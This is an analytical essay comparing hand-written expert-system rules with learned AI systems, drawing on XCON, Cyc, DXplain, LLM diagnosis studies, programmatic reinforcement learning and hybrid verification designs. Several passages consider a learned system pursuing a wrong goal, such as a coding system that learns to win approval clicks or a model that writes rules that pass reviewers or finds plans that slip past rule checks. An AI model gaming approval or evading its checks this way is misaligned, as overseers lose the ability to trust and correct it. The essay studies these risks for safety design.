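Language models can now write rules that look like an expert's, so training again plays a part in producing the rules. In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a driving goal along with traffic laws and physical principles. The model proposed conditions for achieving the goal, merged those that overlapped, and judged which were necessary and which combinations were sufficient. It also translated the conditions into formal logic.

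The design includes a second stage that checks new rules for correct form, contradictions and safety before adding them to the knowledge base. The experiment tested only rule writing, in two driving scenarios, and the researchers left automatic detection of conflicts with existing rules to future work. They also used ChatGPT to extend the lists of laws and principles, so a language model wrote part of the standard for judging the rules.

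In one scenario, a driver has to merge into heavy traffic. The researchers give two of the model's translations, which in plain English are:

- For "the driver maintains control of the vehicle": if a car has a safe distance in front and behind and is not changing lanes, it does not collide.
- For "sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely": if traffic is not dense, the distances in front and behind are safe.

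Both rules are easy to read, and they don't contradict each other. But suppose a car is driving fast on a quiet road, two metres behind a lorry. Traffic isn't dense, so by the distance rule the car has a safe distance in front. It isn't changing lanes, so by the control rule it won't collide. The model has used light traffic as a proxy for a safe distance. Neither rule helps much in the scenario itself, because the traffic is dense and merging normally means changing lanes.

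Rehan and colleagues say that the translations keep the original meaning, which is hard to accept for these two. The model also left out the absence of obstacles from one set of conditions it labeled sufficient for keeping a constant speed on a highway. In the merging scenario, it labeled only two of four conditions necessary when it considered each separately, yet it also answered that removing any one of the four would make merging impossible. The researchers take this as evidence that the conditions depend on each other, but a simpler explanation is that the model gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

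The experiment shows why the defence of hand-written rules doesn't automatically extend to rules written by a model. The model gave a short explanation for each rule, but it generated that explanation too, and the explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the rule. The experiment covered only two scenarios and used a small model from 2024, so it can't show how well newer models write rules.

If a model misunderstands what people want and writes a bad rule, that is an ordinary specification error. It would be more worrying if the model had learned a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system that learns to get people to click "merge", the button that accepts its code, instead of learning to write the code they need. For a long time, the best way to get the click is to write useful code, so the two goals produce the same behaviour. They don't expect their story to come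 true as written, and nothing in the driving experiment suggests that GPT-4o mini had such a goal. But a model that had learned to get its rules approved could write readable rules that were right in every case its reviewers thought to check.

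## What is lost in capability, and whether hybrid systems recover it

Writing rules by hand makes accidental proxies less likely, so the system competently pursues a wrong goal less often. But people can write rules only for the cases they think of, so there are more cases that the system refuses, leaves unfinished or gets wrong. Whether hand-written rules are the better choice depends on how often each kind of failure happens and how much harm it does.

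### A thousand cases

Suppose a hospital is choosing between hand-written rules and a learned system, and 1,000 cases would turn out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Hand-written rules | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 930 |
| Refusal | 200 | 20 |
| Ordinary error | 99 | 44 |
| Competent pursuit of a wrong goal | 1 | 6 |

The rules still produce one competent failure because people can write down a wrong goal, like the planner's "no bacteria present". If a refusal costs r, an ordinary error e and a competent pursuit of a wrong goal w, the expected losses are:

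rules: 200r + 99e + w

learned system: 20r + 44e + 6w

The learned system has the smaller loss when:

w < 36r + 11e

With a refusal costing 1 and an ordinary error 10, the two designs break even at w = 146. Other costs give other answers:

| Situation | r | e | w | Loss with rules | Loss with learned system | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor checks all advice | 1 | 10 | 20 | 1,210 | 580 | Learned |
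| The system acts on its own | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,190 | 6,460 | Rules |
| It acts on its own, and nobody can take over refused cases | 30 | 10 | 1,000 | 7,990 | 7,040 | Learned |
| It acts on its own, and ordinary errors are serious | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 11,100 | 10,420 | Learned |

In three of the four situations, competent failures are at least ten times as bad as any other failure, yet the rule-based system is the better choice in only one of those three. Knowing that competent pursuit of a wrong goal is the worst kind of failure is therefore not enough to choose a system. A clinic with no doctor to take over may reasonably prefer a system whose failures are worse but less frequent.

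In the first row, ordinary errors on 99 cases account for 990 of the rules' loss of 1,210. If the rules could detect those cases and refuse them, their loss would fall to 299 + w. The learned system's loss is 460 + 6w, which is larger whatever w is. On these numbers, the rules' loss is high mainly because they don't detect when a case is outside their range.

The second row depends on the learned system's rate of competent failure, which nobody knows because the published evidence comes mostly from demonstrations. If that rate fell from six to one in 1,000 and the other five cases came out right, the learned system would be a better choice than the rules, but at two in 1,000 it would still be worse. A tester would need about 1,700 cases in a row without a competent failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below break-even, and those cases would have to include conditions in which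 the wrong goal and the intended one lead to different actions.

### Keeping XCON up to date

Digital's records show how much work it took to keep a rule-based system capable. XCON had about 500 rules after the rewrite of 1980. According to Soloway and his co-authors, it had 6,200 seven years into its life, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day.

They say XCON performed satisfactorily but became increasingly difficult to maintain. Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and writing XCON's successor in it. Wright (1993), who is not the Wright who studied hospital alerts, calls the work of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach. He cites an estimate by Digital that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed each year. The estimate comes from Judy Bachant, one of Soloway's co-authors,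 so it doesn't independently confirm Soloway's figure.

These figures count changes, not failures. Many rules presumably changed because Digital had released a new disk drive or cabinet, so much of the work went into keeping XCON's intended range in line with the company's needs. Digital evidently thought this work worthwhile. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a 1989 review by members of the company's own expert-systems team, covers a decade in which Digital built a group of configuration systems.

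Learned systems go out of date too, but their developers can update them by retraining on new data. For XCON, someone had to notice each change in the world, work out which rules it affected, and edit them. A hospital or a small company might not be able to afford that work.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Lenat started Cyc in 1984. His team would write down the everyday knowledge that lets people recognize an exception, rather than add exceptions to one program after another.

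In the rusty car example, a program with general knowledge could use a few broad statements: only living things get measles, cars and dolls are manufactured objects, and no manufactured object is alive. It could then rule out measles for the car, the doll and anything else it knows is manufactured, such as a statue or teapot, without a separate rule for each. The child who has been playing with a felt-tip pen is a harder case because the program would need to know about ink, skin and children.

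The team soon found that everyday statements conflict. For example, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire. Cyc therefore divides its knowledge into contexts, called microtheories, and requires consistency only within each one. Most statements hold by default, and the engine weighs arguments for and against a conclusion.

Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, but it always needed people to enter knowledge by hand. In 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a system with tens of millions of statements. They also explained that a general inference engine is far too slow when its logic is rich enough to express what people say in English, a difficulty the original plan had underestimated. Cyc therefore relied on many special-purpose reasoners to answer in reasonable time.

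Cyc found practical uses. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to help researchers find patients who met complicated criteria. But it did not become the common foundation that would have made other expert systems less brittle. It is hard to judge how much it achieved beyond particular applications, because its builders published few tests that outsiders could repeat. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it.

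Even a complete success would have corrected only a program's model of the world and left its goal unchanged. The hospital planner chose the autoclave even when it correctly predicted the patient's death. A system could also use common sense to interpret its goal and infer that a hospital wants its patients alive. Its designers would then be relying on the system's judgment of what they meant, giving up some of the control that a written goal was supposed to provide.

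### DXplain against language models

Giving a hand-built system and a learned one the same cases measures the loss more directly. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues did this in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025), using DXplain, a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s. DXplain stores profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and relates them to more than 6,100 clinical findings. People curate these profiles by hand, though they aren't if-then rules like MYCIN's. The user enters findings, and the program returns a ranked list of diagnoses.

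The other systems were the March 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. The 36 cases came from real patients and were chosen to be difficult. As far as the researchers could find, none had been published, so the language models had probably not seen them in training. Each system listed 25 diagnoses per case, and the table shows how often the list included the right one.

| System | Without laboratory results | With laboratory results |
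|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 20 of 36 (56%) | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| GPT-4 | 15 of 36 (42%) | 23 of 36 (64%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 of 36 (39%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |

DXplain ranked first in both conditions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers work in the laboratory that built DXplain, although they had never used these cases to develop it.

Two features of the test helped DXplain. First, its knowledge base already contained all 36 correct diagnoses, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a patient has a disease that nobody entered, as with MYCIN and Legionnaires' disease. Second, people read the cases for DXplain, whereas the language models received them as ordinary text. Six physicians picked out the findings, and two of the researchers translated these into DXplain's vocabulary. Picking out findings takes judgment, and in a sample of the cases, all three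 readers agreed on only about a fifth of the findings that any of them had considered relevant.

DXplain's failures were easy to investigate. In nine cases, it missed the diagnosis in every version. One patient with a torn aorta had chest pain for three weeks, and the knowledge base counted that duration too heavily against the diagnosis. In another case, the profile of a blood disorder lacked a relevant laboratory finding. A curator can correct such mistakes by changing a number or adding a finding. Other misses came from DXplain's general tendency to favor common diseases when the symptoms are vague, which is harder to change because it is usually right.

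Six of the nine diagnoses that DXplain missed appeared in at least one language model's list. The pooled lists would therefore have included the right diagnosis for 33 of the 36 patients, compared with 27 for DXplain alone, but someone using them might have had up to 75 diagnoses to read for each version of a case.

### Newer models and fixed vocabularies

The models in that comparison are now old. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its answers for 78 percent of 143 difficult published cases. They say that language models consistently outperform earlier diagnostic programs, including rule-based ones, on such cases. But the earlier programs were tested on different sets of cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

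*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, April 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases that unfold in steps. The models did well at naming the final diagnosis once most of the information was available, but their failure rate often exceeded 80 percent when they had to choose the diagnoses worth considering at the start.

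Much of this comes from the scoring, which gave a model credit only if it included every right option and no wrong one. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85 percent of the time, independently, would fail 80 percent of such questions. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off. They didn't test an expert system, so the result doesn't show whether DXplain would have done better. DXplain only had to include the right diagnosis anywhere in a list of 25.

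The closest recent comparison concerns rare diseases. Doctors often use programs such as Exomiser and PhenoBrain, which match a patient's symptoms, entered as standard codes, against structured descriptions of diseases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their language model, RaDaR, with four such programs. RaDaR put the right disease among its first five suggestions in 54 percent of 1,196 coded cases and 48 percent of another 5,213. It beat all four programs on both sets, even though they had designed it for ordinary text.

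By contrast, Justin Reese and colleagues, who had assembled the larger set, concluded in a 2026 paper that language models had not caught up with the traditional tools. Their project had started with GPT-4 two years earlier, so the difference in results may come from the models tested. It may also matter that Chen and colleagues were testing their own model. The two results suggest that a specialized model can now beat the traditional tools, but not that every language model will.

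Chen and colleagues also measured what a fixed vocabulary leaves out. They gave RaDaR the records of patients at three Chinese hospitals, once as full text and once as coded symptoms only.

| Hospital | Full text | Coded symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 67% | 35% |
| Xuanwu | 73% | 29% |
| Xijing | 84% | 56% |

Some of this drop presumably reflects RaDaR's training on text. But when the researchers looked at individual cases, they found that the coding had introduced mistakes and lost important details. MYCIN was similarly limited to the kinds of facts its builders had provided for. Better rules can't repair this loss, because the information never reaches them.

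All of these studies measure how often a system finds the right diagnosis. They don't show whether any system pursues a wrong goal, so they are evidence about only the capability side of the trade-off.

### Programs and neural networks in games

Games make it easier to see how a system generalizes, because researchers can deliberately change the conditions. In reinforcement learning, a policy determines which action an agent takes in each situation. Most policies are neural networks, but some researchers search for short programs instead. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) claims that these programs can be easier to interpret and verify than networks, and can also generalize better. Its method repeatedly improves a policy that is part network and part program, then searches for a program that imitates the improved policy.

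People can read the result, but they didn't write it, so it can depend on a learned proxy just as a network can.

The claim that programs generalize better than neural networks has become less certain. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still described better generalization as something researchers expected, and called for more theory and experiments. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles, 2025) re-examined four papers in which programs had coped with new conditions and networks had not. After simple changes to their training, the networks generalized as well as the programs. One change was a simpler network with the same few inputs as the program. Another was rewards that allowed safer behaviour, such as driving slowly.

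This suggests that the programs did better partly because they were given less information. A policy can't come to depend on a misleading feature that its designers have removed from its inputs. Rajabpour and colleagues still think programs have an advantage of their own, but that the tests were too easy to reveal it. They want tasks that need structures such as a stack, a list from which a program always removes the newest item first. For example, a robot could retrace its steps out of a maze by storing each turn on a stack and undoing the turns in reverse order. The same few lines of code would work for a route of any length, while a network trained on short routes might fail on long ones.

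In the video game Pong, a learned policy can come to rely on a misleading feature. The computer's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compares agents trained against two hand-written opponents, one that followed the ball all the time and one that followed it only when it was approaching. Agents trained against the constant follower seemed to learn a better policy and often won with the full 21 points. But they also seemed to use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position, so they were likely to do badly against an opponent that moved differently.

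*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that completely outplayed its opponent but could no longer return the ball when the researchers hid the opponent from it.

That paper compares the Pong agent with the CoinRun agent and treats both as misaligned. But the CoinRun agent kept its skill and ran to the wrong place, while the Pong agent could no longer play. The Pong agent's proxy stood for the ball's position, which it needed to know, and did not obviously give it another aim. On this evidence, it was a severe capability failure. Learned systems can be brittle too, so a designer who accepts the risk of goal misgeneralization doesn't always get robust competence in return.

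The hand-written opponent simply moves up if the ball is above its paddle and down otherwise. The trained agent beats it easily, but hiding the agent's paddle would not change how the opponent plays. Its author knew that the ball was what mattered, so the rule does not depend on the agent's paddle.

Concept bottlenecks are meant to give a learned agent some of that protection. The agent has to base its decisions on a limited set of human-readable concepts, such as object positions. Someone who finds the opponent's paddle among them can remove it and retrain the agent. A person still has to recognize that the feature is misleading, as with a rule about "over 75".

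### Where a hybrid puts its learned part

Hybrid systems combine learned components with explicit rules or proofs. Their designers hope to get most of a learned system's range while keeping the readability of rules. How well a hybrid system protects against a wrong goal depends on what the learned component does.

In the most modest hybrid, a language model reads the case and a system of hand-built knowledge makes the decision. Feldman and colleagues report preliminary work in which a model extracted findings from a patient's notes and translated them into DXplain's vocabulary, a task physicians did in their study. DXplain would still rank the diagnoses, so the language model would have little opportunity to pursue a goal. It could still rely on a proxy, such as inferring pneumonia from the name of the hospital, and pass a false finding to sound rules. This arrangement also can't recover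 details that DXplain's vocabulary can't express.

In a more ambitious arrangement, the learned component proposes an answer or a plan, and the system then checks it against explicit knowledge. Lenat and Marcus suggested in 2023 that Cyc could catch false statements by language models and supply a chain of reasons for the true ones. The models could also propose new statements for Cyc.

"Guaranteed safe" AI, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues described in 2024, requires a stronger check. It combines a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The learned system can be entirely opaque because people rely on the proof.

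Such a proof depends on the model and the specification being right, as the hospital planner shows. If the model omits the fact that an autoclave kills people, the verifier can validly prove that the patient survives sterilization. If the specification doesn't require the patient to survive, the verifier will also approve the plan. When people write both the model and the specification, a fault in either is a mistaken assumption or a specification error. But if a learned component helps write them, it can introduce a learned proxy where nobody is checking for one.

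Suppose we add a check like this to the earlier example, using rules to screen everything the learned system proposes and turn whatever they reject into a refusal. They reject 60 of its 930 correct answers, 14 of its 44 ordinary errors and 5 of its 6 competent failures. That leaves 870 correct answers, 99 refusals, 30 ordinary errors and 1 competent failure. With the costs in the second row of the earlier table, the loss is 1,399, which is lower than for either the rules alone (2,190) or the unchecked system (6,460).

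Now suppose the check rejects the same correct answers and ordinary errors but none of the competent failures. The loss is 6,394, almost the same as with no check, so nearly all the benefit comes from catching those few failures. They are likely to be hard to catch. An ordinary error has no particular tendency to get past the rules, but a system that is good at pursuing a wrong goal may find a plan that the rules permit, much as the planner found a way past the locked door. If its developers also trained it on proposals that passed the check, the training would have selected for this ability.

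Conjecture, an AI company in London, has proposed limiting the learned components themselves. Under its plan for "cognitive emulation", published in 2023, a system would solve problems in steps that resemble human reasoning, and people would understand and limit what each part can do. A language model might do many small jobs within such a system, but not the whole task. A component with a wrong goal could then do less to pursue it. The proposal leaves open how much capability would remain under these limits, and small steps that each look reasonable can still add up to an unwanted plan.

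Readable reasoning steps also don't guarantee that the output can be checked. *CoreThink* (Vaghasiya, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial "symbolic reasoning layer" that runs on top of existing language models. By the company's own figures, the layer solved 62 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Lite, a programming test, compared with 57 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the other models for which the report gives a score. More importantly for the problem of wrong goals, the layer doesn't translate problems into formal logic, so its output is not a proof that a separate program could verify. If the figures hold up, they show that a hybrid can gain capability, but not that it keeps the right goals.

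The learned component has the most influence when it writes the rules. In the design by Rehan and colleagues, whose driving rules confused light traffic with a safe distance, a language model translates the rules into logic and a solver is supposed to check them. But the model determines which conditions are necessary and sufficient from its ordinary-language versions, because the researchers found that language models reason better in that form, so the solver's tests wouldn't cover this step. A trained network also makes the moment-to-moment decisions in their broader design, so learned components both help define the goal and act on it.

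### The case for hybrids

Supporters of hybrids can argue that checking a plan is usually easier than finding one, so a fairly simple set of rules can usefully constrain a much more capable system, even if a wrong goal could still get in. The rules also don't have to cover everything people care about. "Never give a drug to which the patient is allergic" is much easier to write than a full description of good medicine, and it rules out some harmful plans whatever goal produced them.

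They can also point out that a hybrid's refusals are more useful than MYCIN's. When a rule rejects a proposal, the system can show the doctor both the proposal and the reason for rejecting it. The doctor may know that the rule doesn't apply, as with the child who needs tetracycline. This would recover some correct answers that the check rejects, but it brings back the problem of users who accept or override too readily.

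Language models could also make explicit rules less brittle. A model trained on text about autoclaves would probably suggest that the planner's description of sterilizing should list death as an effect. Lenat's team tried to supply such knowledge one statement at a time. A person could review the model's suggestions, which is less work than thinking of them, and a bad suggestion would do harm only if the reviewer accepted it.

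These are good reasons to expect a hybrid to be more capable than rules alone, and to handle specified dangers better than an unchecked learned system. The reasons are weaker for dangers nobody has thought of, since the check wouldn't cover them and the reviewer wouldn't be looking for them. Direct evidence is also scarce. The proposals by Lenat and Marcus, Conjecture, and Dalrymple and colleagues were research plans when they appeared, and Rehan and colleagues tested only the writing of rules.

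The rules that check a learned system would also need upkeep. A hybrid that advised on drugs would need new rules whenever a drug gained a new use or form, like the nasal spray that caused the error in the alert for smokers. Rehan and colleagues hope to reduce this work by tying each group of rules to a particular goal, so that a change affects only that group, and by having a language model draft the changes. If half the rules changed every year, as at Digital, and a model drafted all the changes, it could write most of the rules meant to keep learned systems in check within a few years.
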